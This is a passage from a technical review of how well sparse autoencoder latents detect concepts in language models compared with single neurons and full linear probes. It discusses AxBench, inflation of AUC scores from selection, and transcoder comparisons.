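
### When one latent is not enough

Whether a single latent can match a concept depends partly on the SAE's design. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a latent as the set of inputs that activate it. In an SAE with the original ReLU design, which sets negative values to zero, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. It can match a concept exactly only if some flat boundary separates all the positives from all the negatives. If the positives are surrounded by negatives, several latents may still isolate them together, each excluding negatives in a different direction. In a Top-K SAE, a latent's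 value must also be among the K largest for it to be active. Competing latents can therefore cut off parts of its region, leaving the region enclosed on several sides.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 15 concepts: the ten classes of Imagenette, a small image collection, and the five ratings, from one to five stars, of sentences from Yelp reviews. They trained SAEs of many widths and sparsity levels on embeddings from separate image and text models. They ranked the latents by F1 for each concept and counted an example as positive only if all of the top N latents were active on it, with N up to 20.

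Among the ReLU SAEs, 13 of the 15 concepts scored best with several latents. When the comparison also included Top-K SAEs, 12 of the 15 scored best with a single Top-K latent. For the tench, a fish, combining five latents in one set of ReLU SAEs raised F1 from 0.446 to 0.768. The best score for the tench in any ReLU SAE was 0.87, while a single Top-K latent reached 0.98.

The first result is probably somewhat exaggerated. Zhang and colleagues chose the best N using the test scores, and 19 of the 20 possible values of N involve several latents, so chance alone would favour combinations. The same bias worked against the single Top-K latents, which makes their success more convincing. Combining latents by requiring all of them to be active can remove false positives but can't recover missed examples, whereas a k-sparse probe can do both. The results are also F1 scores, which penalise false positives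 more heavily than AUC does when only about one image in ten is positive, as here.

Even the best-matching latent may represent a similar concept instead of the intended one. Zhang and colleagues also examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, using tokens labelled by their first letter. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that was active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. Only 5% of these latents closely matched their letter. The one for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seemed to detect a "b" near the start. A written rule for this latent had an F1 of 0.93 on held-out tokens but 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. Choosing a latent by its description has the same problem, because a description that fits a sample of texts well may not fit the rest.

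### How searching inflates a score

Selecting the best of many latents and then quoting its AUC on the same texts gives an impressive number even if every latent is useless. For a continuous score that has nothing to do with the labels, the standard deviation of the AUC is

SD = √( (n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋) )

With 50 positives and 50 negatives, the AUROC of a useless unit has a standard deviation of 0.058, so a single useless unit will usually score between about 0.38 and 0.62. The highest of 2,304 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 73,728 is about 4.3 above it. The best of 2,304 useless residual-stream coordinates should therefore score about 0.70, and the best of 73,728 useless latents about 0.75. Allowing negative weights doubles the number of chances and adds roughly 0.01 to these scores.

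The effect shrinks as the number of labels grows. With 512 positive and 512 negative examples, the best of the 73,728 useless latents would have an AUC of only about 0.58. With five of each, the examples can be ranked in 252 equally likely patterns of positives and negatives, one of which places every positive above every negative, so about 290 of the latents would have an AUC of 1.

Testing the chosen latent on new texts removes this bias. Part of the latent's score in the search comes from chance patterns in the training texts, such as a few positives that happened to activate it. Those patterns don't recur in an independent sample, and the latent was chosen without using that sample, so a useless latent has an expected AUC of 0.5 there. The researcher must also choose the layer, the SAE and the value of k without using the test scores, or the bias returns. In the neutrino study, one latent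 had an AUC of 0.832 on the data used to find it and 0.840 on held-out data, so the search had not noticeably inflated its score.

Held-out data doesn't make the search more accurate. Suppose one latent detects the concept, with a true AUC of 0.70, and the other 73,727 are useless. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, the real latent would have the highest AUC only about one time in five. The rest of the time, the researcher would select a useless latent and find a held-out AUC near 0.5. A wider SAE may be more likely to contain a good latent, but it also has more useless latents that could outscore the good one by chance. A held-out sample also doesn't help if the whole dataset has the same flaw, such as positives that are longer than negatives.

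These calculations assume continuous scores, and ties change the results a great deal. A latent that is active on one text in a sample of 100 can score at most 0.51, because the other 99 are tied at zero. If each of the 73,728 useless latents is active on 1% of texts, the best one should score only about 0.55, compared with 0.70 for the best residual-stream coordinate. Without held-out data, the search can therefore inflate the dense baseline's score more than the SAE's.

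Taking each latent's highest value across all the tokens of a text makes ties rarer. A latent that is active on one token in 460, the average given earlier, would be active somewhere in about 20% of 100-token texts if its activity were spread evenly. The best useless latent would then score about 0.67. Real latents differ widely in how often they are active, and a search for the highest score will tend to pick the more active ones.

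Correlation between latents also weakens the effect, because two latents that rank the texts similarly don't provide two independent chances at a high score. The reduction is modest because the expected maximum grows slowly with the number of candidates. If the 73,728 latents behaved like a tenth as many independent ones, the best continuous score would fall from 0.75 to about 0.72.

### AxBench

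*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared selecting latents by description with selecting them by labels. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and two in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. The concepts were machine-written descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, published on the website Neuronpedia, such as "references to debugging processes and tools". Every concept therefore came with a latent that was supposed to represent it, which should have favoured the SAEs.

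The texts were synthetic. For each concept, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the positives by answering instructions while working the concept into its responses. The Gemma model wrote the negatives by answering instructions about general topics, code and mathematics with no concept added. The test set also contained hard negatives, in which GPT-4o mini used a word related to the concept in a different sense. Each concept had 72 positives and 72 negatives for training, and about 72 texts in total for testing.

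Wu and colleagues scored two latents for each concept. "SAE" is the latent whose description defined the concept, and "SAE-A" is the latent with the highest AUC on the 144 training texts. They compared these with a mean-difference direction, a linear probe, and a bag-of-words classifier, which is a logistic regression on word counts that doesn't use the model's activations. The table shows the average test AUC.

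| Detector | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference direction | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| Latent chosen by labels (SAE-A) | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.917 |
| Bag of words | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| Latent chosen by description (SAE) | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 |

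The latent chosen by description scores 0.247 below the mean-difference direction. Choosing the latent by labels recovers 0.222 of this, about 90%. The remaining 0.025 is the gap between the best latent found and a direction built from the labels. The paper's abstract says that SAEs "are not competitive", but for detection, most of the gap comes from how the latents were picked. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions often focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts, which explains at least part of the poor performance.

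The latent chosen by labels still makes over 40% more errors than the mean-difference direction, putting 8.3% of pairs in the wrong order compared with 5.8%. SAE-A was scored on separate test texts, so the search did not inflate its result.

The 0.222 gap probably overstates how much poor descriptions hurt detection, because choosing a latent with labels can also pick one that detects something other than the concept. GPT-4o mini wrote the positives and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so a latent that responds to GPT-4o mini's style would score well on the training texts for any concept. The hard negatives in the test set only partly correct for this. A baseline that used only word counts had an average AUC of 0.914, almost the same as SAE-A. Wu and colleagues included this baseline because it exploits statistical quirks of machine-written text.

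Rumbelow's results give another reason for caution, because they show that a high average AUC on this benchmark doesn't require a separate detector for each concept. Her method groups similar activations into regions and uses an activation's similarity to a region's average as a detector. For layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, she picked one region per concept with the same rule as SAE-A. A dictionary with only 226 regions had an average AUC of 0.889 across 500 concepts, so many concepts must have shared a detector.

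Rumbelow's larger dictionaries help explain the remaining gap. The best, with 5,796 regions, scored 0.937, compared with 0.911 for SAE-A and 0.946 for the mean-difference direction. Selecting from a ready-made list therefore need not lower the score by more than about 0.01 on this test, and most of SAE-A's shortfall comes from the latents or from how they produce a score. Every text gets a graded similarity to a region, whereas many texts leave a latent at zero and are therefore tied. Rumbelow's figure is the best of ten configurations, so it may be slightly too high.

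Wu and colleagues also measured F1 after adding 3,600 negatives per concept, so that only about 1% of the examples were positive. In layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, F1 fell from 0.765 to 0.281 for the latents chosen by description and from 0.918 to 0.711 for the mean-difference direction. These latents therefore didn't overtake the mean-difference direction, although a sparse latent can in principle overtake a graded detector when positives are rare. The comparison doesn't include SAE-A, so it doesn't show whether better-chosen latents would have kept a higher F1.

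### Relabelling latents from tagged posts

If most of the loss comes from descriptions, better labels should help. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the Neuronpedia descriptions with labels based on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag posts by topic. For each post, they calculated the share of tokens on which a latent was active and predicted a tag if that share exceeded a threshold. They then looked for latents and tags that matched well.

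Their matching score is a version of F1 that replaces the tag's real frequency with a fixed one, π₀. With r and f again the shares of positives and negatives that the latent flags, the score is

F1 = 2r / ( 2r + f(1 − π₀)/π₀ + (1 − r) )

They set π₀ to 0.001, which penalises false positives severely. The latent from the earlier F1 table scores only 0.10 at this frequency. Without its 1% of false positives, it would score 0.75, but its AUC would rise only from 0.795 to 0.80. Their rule therefore favours selective latents much more strongly than the AUC rule used in SAE-A. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed latents with little influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs.

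Jørgensen and Hansen tested the new labels by steering, setting a latent to a high value while the model generated text and checking whether the labelled concept appeared. In *AxBench*, SAEs had an average steering score of 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 2, against 0.615 for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. Steering Gemma-2-9B through latents came close to the LoRA score with labels from several of the forums, but prompting still worked better.

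More accurate matching of latents to concepts explains only part of the improvement. The new concepts are simple tags such as "baseball", and prompting also scored higher on them than on the Neuronpedia descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent and kept only the best-matching latent-concept pairs, whereas *AxBench* sampled its concepts from the full list.

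The reply's results support the view that the Neuronpedia descriptions make the latents look worse at detection than they are. Removing the filter for influence on the output made only a modest difference, so latents chosen largely for matching the tags also tended to produce the right concept when steered. This makes it less likely that the matches were accidents of the Stack Exchange data. But the paper reports no AUC on held-out posts and no comparison with a probe trained on the same tags, so we can't tell how much of *AxBench*'s detection gap better labels would close. Steering also uses a latent's direction in the decoder, while detection uses the encoder's rule for when the latent is active, so success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. In *AxBench*, choosing latents by AUC raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165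 to 0.157.

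## Single neurons as the baseline

The most direct baseline for a latent is to run the same search on the model's own units. If some neuron detects Korean text as well as the best latent does, training an SAE has not improved detection of that concept. Papers use the word "neuron" for different kinds of units, so the significance of a latent outperforming neurons depends on which kind the paper tested.

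### Neurons and arbitrary axes

An MLP's design gives its neuron axes a special status that residual-stream coordinates lack. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice, using 21 two-word phrases such as "social security". They multiplied a layer's neuron activations by a random matrix, so that each new coordinate was a random mixture of all the neurons. They then took the 100 neurons and the 100 mixtures whose average activations differed most between positive and negative examples, fitted a probe to each one, and compared the best 50 from each set by F1 on held-out texts. The neurons scored higher than the mixtures, averaged over five random matrices. If the neuron axes were arbitrary, the two sets should have scored about the same.

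By design, a residual-stream channel is more like a mixture than a single neuron. Single channels are therefore a weak baseline, and although the SAE in Gao and colleagues' test beat them, a much simpler method might too.

Neurons in most current open models are slightly more complicated than the ones Gurnee and colleagues studied. In a gated MLP, each neuron's value is a product,

a = σ(g) × u

where g and u are two different weighted sums of the layer's input and σ is the nonlinear function. The model still computes the product separately for each neuron, so the axes keep their status. But u can be positive or negative, which gives each neuron two ends. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that the two ends respond to nearly perpendicular input directions, and they recommend treating them as separate units. This matters most for interpretability ratings, because someone shown examples from both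 ends may see two unrelated meanings and call the neuron polysemantic.

### Matching the layer, the candidates and the rule

An SAE trained on an MLP's neuron activations is easy to compare with the neurons because both describe the same vector. An SAE trained on the residual stream halfway through a model is harder to compare with neurons. The stream contains contributions from every earlier MLP, so the neuron most like a given latent could be in any of those layers. Searching only the nearest MLP would make the neurons look worse than they are.

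The number of candidates also usually differs. One MLP layer of Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 neurons, or 18,432 candidates if high and low activations are counted separately. Its residual stream has 2,304 coordinates, and the SAEs in this literature have from about 16,000 to over 100,000 latents. Testing on held-out texts removes the advantage that a larger pool gets from chance matches, but a larger pool is still more likely to contain a unit that really does overlap with the concept, even if training had nothing to do with the overlap.

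*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* deals with this by subtracting the score that an untrained SAE of the same size gets from the same search. The study matched latents of the image models CLIP and DINOv2 to attributes that people had labelled, such as a bird's striped belly. Wider SAEs matched the labels better, but their matched latents tended to respond less reliably to the change between paired synthetic images that differed in a single attribute. So at least some of a wider SAE's advantage in a matching test comes from having more units to choose from.

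Whether to search equal numbers of neurons and latents depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who needs a detector can reasonably search the whole dictionary, since it is made wide to find more concepts. A fairer test of whether latents are better units than neurons would draw equal numbers of each or compare typical ones.

Using the same selection rule for both can still treat them unequally. The difference-in-averages rule favours units with large values, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the typical size of strong neuron activations in the Qwen 3 models grows about tenfold from early to late layers. A search that pooled neurons from all layers would therefore mostly return late ones. Searching each layer separately avoids this problem.

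### What single neurons can detect

The most extensive early evidence on neurons as detectors comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who probed seven Pythia models, ranging from one with 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons to one with 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons. They tested over 100 features, including parts of speech, programming languages and the occupations of people named in the text, and scored the probes mainly by F1. The study tested classification but did not include an SAE.

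Single neurons did best on properties of whole passages. After averaging each neuron's value over a passage, the researchers found neurons that were active almost exclusively in French text, in code written in the Go language, or in US patent documents. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model was active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Setting a French neuron to zero raised the 70-million-parameter model's loss on French text by 8% and hardly changed its loss on other text. Doing the same to a French neuron in the largest model raised the loss by only 0.2%.

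Many single neurons also separated two-word phrases from the negative examples almost perfectly, but they responded to many unrelated phrases too. For each phrase, the data had 2,000 short texts ending in the phrase and 8,000 negatives. Of the negatives, 4,000 ended in the phrase's first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ended in its second word preceded by a different word. Because every negative contained a word from the target phrase, the test could not show whether a neuron also responded to unrelated phrases. On a much wider sample of text, the same neurons were active on a huge variety of them. One that detected "prime factors" also responded to "International Coven".

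One neuron seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 above 0.95, but titles made up less than half of its activity. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negatives to affect the score. Titles and section headings are similar enough that "heading detector" would be a fair description, whereas no short description would fit the "prime factors" case.

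The strength of the neuron baseline also depends on the model and the layer. The larger Pythia models had single neurons for some facts about people, while the smaller ones did not, but detection of parts of speech and two-word phrases changed little with size. Statistics of the weights suggested that the first quarter of the layers rely on superposition much more than later ones, so an SAE should beat neurons more easily in early layers.

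### Rating typical latents and neurons

Bricken and colleagues made the best-known comparison between latents and neurons. Their model had a single MLP layer with 512 neurons, and they trained the SAE on those same neurons' activations, which made the design very clean in one respect. The main SAE had 4,096 latents, of which they left out 168 that were never active in 100 million examples and 292 that were almost never active.

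One of the paper's authors then rated latents and neurons without being told which was which. He looked at examples from the whole range of each unit's activity and scored how confidently he could describe the unit, how well the examples fitted the description, and whether the unit's effect on the model's predictions made sense. He rated 412 activity ranges from 162 units. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he couldn't guess what the neuron represented. He may often have been able to tell the two apart anyway, since latents are active on far fewer tokens.

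Latents also scored higher than neurons in automated ratings. Anthropic's Claude wrote a description of each unit (a latent or neuron) from examples, then used it to predict the unit's activity on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for latents. Claude also used the descriptions to judge which words each unit makes more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

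These methods all start with a unit and look for a concept that fits it, whereas a classification test starts with a concept and looks for a unit that fits it. The ratings also describe typical units, while a classification test counts only the best one. If 500 of a layer's 512 neurons were uninterpretable but the other 12 were each an excellent detector of a different concept, the layer would do very badly in the ratings and very well in a classification test limited to those 12 concepts.

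Bricken and colleagues came closer to a classification test with four latents that they chose because the concepts were easy to check by computer. They labelled tokens by rule, for example by whether the characters were Arabic, and correlated each latent's activity with the labels. The correlation was 0.80 for DNA sequences, 0.74 for Arabic script, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. They attributed the low base64 figure mostly to a rule that labelled too much text as base64.

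To check that the Arabic latent wasn't a copy of a neuron that already detected Arabic, "Towards Monosemanticity" looked for neurons with Arabic among the 20 examples that activated them most. It found one, and only one of that neuron's 20 examples was Arabic. The neuron whose activity correlated best with the Arabic latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and was also the closest match for the Hebrew latent. The closest neuron to the base64 latent responded to base64, but also to HTML labels, parts of web addresses and other code.

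This is good evidence that the latents are more specific than any neuron in the layer. The comparison somewhat favors the latents, though, because the researchers chose concepts for which they already had a good latent and then looked for a matching neuron. A concept chosen independently of the SAE might have had a good neuron and no good latent. The researchers also didn't report how well the neurons predicted the labels.

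### How often a latent copies a neuron

Templeton and colleagues repeated the comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, with SAEs applied to the residual stream in the middle of the model. They took a random sample of latents from an SAE with about a million and computed each one's correlation with every neuron in every earlier layer. For 82% of the latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. The latents didn't correlate strongly with any residual-stream coordinate either. Automated descriptions again predicted activity better for latents than for neurons, in a comparison of 100 random latents with 100 random neurons.

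A neuron that correlates weakly with a latent can still be a good detector by AUC. Suppose a latent is active on 0.1% of tokens, and a neuron is active on all of those tokens and on another 1% that are unrelated. If each is treated as either active or inactive, their correlation is 0.30. Yet the neuron separates the latent's tokens from random others with an AUC of 0.995. The 82% figure therefore shows that most latents are not copies of neurons, but it doesn't show how many would beat the best neuron in a typical classification test.

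Shabalin and Piotrowski found far more overlap in transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. They counted a latent as a copy of a neuron if both its input and output directions closely matched the neuron's. In one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, two thirds of the way through the model, 8.9% of latents were copies, but they accounted for 63.8% of all latent activity. A copy was typically active about a third as often as its neuron, which suggests the transcoder keeps a neuron's clearer responses and drops many of the others.

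The two findings are compatible. Templeton and colleagues counted latents, so their figure is more comparable to the 8.9% than to the 63.8%. A transcoder also approximates a single MLP, whereas the residual stream mixes the outputs of many layers.

The copies also seem to be the most reproducible part of a transcoder. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with a million latents twice, from different random starting points, only about 22,000 latents in one run had a close match in the other. Nearly half of these were copies of neurons, in a layer with 20,480 neuron ends.

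### Classification tests with neurons and latents

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the standard SAEBench tests on MLP neurons as if they were latents, and compared the neurons with published SAEs trained on the output of the same MLP. In the k-sparse probing test, accuracy in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B was 0.846 for the SAE and 0.827 for the neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.879 for the SAE and 0.876 for the neurons. Both differences are within the noise that Chanin measured at k = 1 on the older version of this test.

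The neurons had the advantage of not being sparse. When Ye and colleagues kept only the ten strongest neurons on each token and set the others to zero, accuracy fell from 0.827 to 0.768 in Gemma and from 0.876 to 0.832 in Llama. A good part of the information a classifier gets from neurons therefore comes from weak or moderate activity, which is also the hardest to interpret. Ten active neurons is a strict limit, and the drop would presumably be smaller with a looser one.

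The largest comparison by AUC is more favourable to neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons split by sign with published transcoders on eight models, using the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues. They selected units by difference in averages on the training texts. The table shows the average AUC with one unit and with sixteen, and the number of tasks on which either side led by more than 0.005 with one unit.

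| Model | Neurons, k = 1 | Transcoder, k = 1 | Tasks won (neurons / transcoder) | Neurons, k = 16 | Transcoder, k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.843 | 79 / 15 | 0.925 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.849 | 70 / 18 | 0.919 | 0.907 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.829 | 83 / 13 | 0.921 | 0.900 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.872 | 0.802 | 87 / 8 | 0.913 | 0.882 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.864 | 0.819 | 79 / 15 | 0.909 | 0.890 |
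| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.861 | 0.817 | 83 / 6 | 0.906 | 0.887 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.855 | 0.811 | 82 / 12 | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.837 | 0.785 | 80 / 15 | 0.886 | 0.859 |

The neurons did better in every model, though there were usually far fewer of them to choose from. In another, somewhat different set of averages in the same paper, the neurons also did better in all eight models, by 0.011 to 0.071.

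The absolute scores are probably a little too high, because each task's score comes from the layer with the best test AUC. Neurons and latents were both scored this way, so it is unlikely to explain a lead this large. The difference in density might explain more of it. The test uses only the last token of each text, where sparse latents give many pairs of texts the same score and neurons give hardly any the same score. The latents also came from transcoders, and residual-stream SAEs might do better or worse.

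Most of the tasks on which transcoders did better involved detecting two-word phrases, so Shabalin and Piotrowski built a larger test with 1,500 phrases. Half of the texts for each phrase ended in the phrase, and the other half contained only one of its words in the matching position. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron had an average AUC between 0.85 and 0.89, depending on the layer, and the best single latent between 0.96 and 0.99. For Qwen 3 4B, the ranges were 0.95 to 0.96 for the neuron and 0.98 to 0.99 for the latent.

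They then looked up the passage of ordinary web text that most strongly activated each chosen unit. This passage contained the phrase for 75.6% of the latents chosen from Gemma and none of the neurons. So a neuron in Qwen could have an AUC of about 0.95 for a phrase and almost certainly respond mainly to something else, like the "prime factors" neuron in Pythia. Latents could have the same problem. Two transcoders for Qwen had similar AUCs, but the strongest example contained the phrase for 21.7% of the latents chosen from one and only 2.6% of those chosen from the other.

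The same caution applies to the AUC results on the 113 tasks. Shabalin and Piotrowski warn that the top-scoring neurons may only correlate with the labelled concept and represent something else when they are most active. In their experiments, neurons have a higher average AUC than latents on broad concepts, but the evidence that latents represent narrow concepts is much stronger than the evidence that neurons do.

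Single neurons may become better at detecting narrow concepts as models change. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs and uses only a few of them on any token, so the model has many more neurons. Among these neurons, the strongest example contained the phrase in 20.1% of cases, about the same as for the better Qwen transcoder.

### Coordinates that are not neurons

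Two recent papers report that axes with no nonlinearity of their own are harder to beat than expected. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) uses coordinates from a singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions of a matrix. For each class of text, the researchers used 600 texts to choose one coordinate and its sign, then measured AUC on 1,200 others. They did the same with SAEs trained on combinations of those coordinates. The raw coordinates beat the SAEs' average AUC in all 18 settings, by 0.0002 to 0.18.

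The 18 settings provide fewer than 18 separate tests, because they compare each of nine raw scores with SAEs at two levels of sparsity. The SAEs also had only 1,024 latents, far fewer than most of those discussed so far. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every coordinate outside an MLP is a weak baseline. Coordinates chosen for their importance to a matrix are not arbitrary, even if no nonlinearity distinguishes them from other directions.

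*TRAIL-UKB* (2026) studies a transformer that models the course of people's illnesses. It scores each unit by how well a set of rules recovers the unit's activity, measured by the Matthews correlation. Hidden-state coordinates, set to zero below a threshold, had a median score of 0.751, compared with 0.699 for SAE latents and 0.220 for random directions. If the coordinates were as arbitrary as their design suggests, they should have scored about the same as the random directions. The study used different criteria for coordinates and random directions when deciding which units count as active, which may explain some of the gap but probably not most of it.

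The coordinates left 81% of the variance in the model's state unexplained, while the SAE left 0.2%. *TRAIL-UKB* prefers the SAE for this reason, though it accepts that individual coordinates can still be informative despite poor reconstruction. The reconstruction error of the other units doesn't matter to someone who only wants to detect one disease pattern.

### Changing facts and tracing circuits

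Other studies compare latents and neurons by changing the model's activations to test whether these units affect its answers. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tried to change which country the model places a city in without changing the continent, and the reverse. For example, they might copy some units' values from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris. If those units carry only the country, the model should place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. They learned which latents to copy for each of four published SAEs, and also learned which neurons to copy.

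The SAEs struggled to match the neurons, and none came close to directions trained specifically for the task. The test compared sets of units, so it can't show whether the best single latent beats the best single neuron. Comparing sets also gives neurons one advantage, because copying all the neurons of a representation transfers it perfectly, while copying all the latents transfers only what the SAE can reconstruct.

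Research on circuits, the chains of units through which a model computes an answer, has also revived interest in neurons. Many researchers had assumed that circuits of neurons would be too large and tangled to read. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), from the research lab Transluce, challenges this assumption. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, it shows that the methods used for transcoders can, in some settings, find circuits of raw neurons that are as small and as faithful to the model as circuits of learned latents.

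In their own experiments, they replaced MLPs with only the most active neurons plus a trained linear correction, and the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders. But the transcoders reproduced the MLPs' outputs more accurately, so some of the structure that transcoders learn improves reconstruction without helping to preserve the model's predictions. On a measure of how much of a circuit the units account for, one family of transcoders scored above neurons and another below.

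Both lines of work are consistent with the finding that typical latents are easier to describe than typical neurons. A neuron with several unrelated meanings can still be essential to a computation, because later layers combine it with other neurons that share only one of those meanings.

### Concepts spread over several neurons

Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer of Pythia that all responded to "social security". Each also responded to many other phrases, some of them more strongly. These other phrases were mostly different for each neuron, so adding the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination in the data.

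A latent that detects "social security" would easily beat each of these neurons. This would show that SAE training, without using labels, had gathered into one latent a concept that the model spreads over several neurons. That would directly help anyone who wants to name the parts of a model or read off what is active on a token.

A single latent can outperform a single neuron even when the concept is easy to detect from several neurons together. In the phrase test on Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured an average lead of about 0.10 in AUC for single latents over single neurons. When each probe could use eight units, the lead fell below 0.01, because eight neurons together scored about 0.985. With labelled examples of the phrase, a very small classifier on the raw neurons can therefore detect it nearly as well as the latent, and the classifier could also use more than eight neurons.

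## Probes on full activations as the baseline

A linear probe on the full activation can use far more information than a handful of neurons provides. On Gemma-2-9B, the model in the largest comparison of this kind, the probe can use all 3,584 coordinates of the residual stream.

### What a full probe can do

A linear probe can use any direction in the activations and is trained to detect the concept, whereas a neuron's direction is learned through language modelling and a sparse autoencoder latent's direction is learned by minimizing reconstruction loss.

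A probe can use the same weights as a latent. Before the encoder sets small values to zero, latent i is the weighted sum eᵢ · x + bᵢ, where eᵢ is row i of the encoder matrix E. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, a probe with w = eᵢ ranks the texts that activate the latent first, in the same order as the latent does. It also ranks the remaining texts, which the latent leaves tied at zero. Unless its ranking of those texts is worse than chance, the probe does at least as well as the latent. With enough labels, the best linear probe should rarely do worse than a single latent.

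This reasoning doesn't extend to classifiers that use several latents. The SAE sets each inactive latent to zero separately before the classifier adds them up, so their sum is not a linear function of the activation. A classifier that adds a latent for goalkeepers to one for quarterbacks could pick out two clusters of activations that no single flat boundary could separate from the rest. A fair test therefore also needs some baselines that can draw curved boundaries.

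### The argument from overfitting

The case for SAEs as classifiers depends on how easily a large probe overfits. A linear classifier with d inputs and an offset can separate any d + 1 points in general position, whatever their labels. With 3,584 inputs, it can therefore fit 1,024 training examples perfectly even if the labels are random. Only regularisation, a penalty on large weights, discourages it from memorising them. A classifier on 16 fixed latents can fit arbitrary labels on at most 17 points, so if it fits 1,024 examples well, it has almost certainly found a real pattern.

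Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study they led, that they expected probes on full activations to do better when labels are plentiful, because an SAE loses some information. They hoped that where a full probe is hard to train, the SAE's short list of latents would more than make up for that loss.

Mislabeling examples has much the same effect as having fewer of them. Randomly flipping a fraction q of the labels in a balanced dataset shrinks the difference between the two groups' average activations to 1 − 2q of its true size, but leaves the sampling noise about the same. So n of these labels are roughly as useful as n(1 − 2q)² correct ones. With 40% of the labels flipped, 1,024 examples are about as useful as 41 correctly labeled ones.

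But choosing the 16 latents usually relies on the same scarce or faulty labels. There are about 2¹⁸⁰ ways to choose 16 latents from 16,384. The usual ranking by difference in averages doesn't try them all, but with very few labels it can still pick useless latents that separate the training examples by chance. The argument that a short list guards against overfitting is therefore weakest when labels are scarcest, because the labels must be good enough to choose the list.

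### The design of the 113-task study

Kantamneni and colleagues tested the argument on their 113 datasets, in a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and took the activation at the last token after layer 20, where the baselines did best. They then trained five kinds of classifier on the full activation:

- logistic regression, with a penalty on the squared weights
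- regression on the activation's main directions of variation (its principal components), up to 100 of them
- nearest neighbours, which classifies a text by the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees
- a small neural network with one to three hidden layers

The last three can draw curved boundaries. Each method had ten settings to choose from, such as the strength of the penalty or the number of neighbours.

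Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes. The regression penalized the absolute size of the weights, which pushes unhelpful weights to zero. Each task had six SAE probes, one for each number of latents on each of three Gemma Scope SAEs, which had about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. In a pilot comparison, width hardly mattered but denser SAEs gave better probes, so the SAE chosen at each width was the one with the highest L0.

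The researchers' method for choosing settings depended on the number of labelled examples. With more than 128, they held out a fifth for validation. With 4 to 128, they used cross-validation, which holds out different examples in turn. With 3 or fewer, they could only choose the settings that best fitted the training examples.

### The quiver of arrows

The researchers wanted to know how much someone who already has good classifiers would gain from SAE probes. They called their procedure the "quiver of arrows", where each method is an arrow:

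1. Train every baseline and record its AUC on the validation examples.
2. Take the baseline with the highest validation AUC and record its AUC on the test set.
3. Add the SAE probes to the options and repeat the choice.
4. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

The table works through three invented tasks, with one baseline and one SAE probe for simplicity.

| Task | Baseline, validation / test | SAE probe, validation / test | Test AUC without SAE option | Test AUC with SAE option | Change |
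|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.91 / 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| B | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 | +0.03 |
| C | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 |

The average change is about +0.003. On task A, the SAE probe looked better in validation but turned out worse. On task C, it would have been slightly better, but the validation scores did not show this.

Choosing methods by test AUC would hide both problems. The changes would be 0, +0.03 and +0.01, and the average change would rise to +0.013. The best test score from a longer list of methods can never be lower than the best from a shorter one, so this approach can't show that adding a method does harm.

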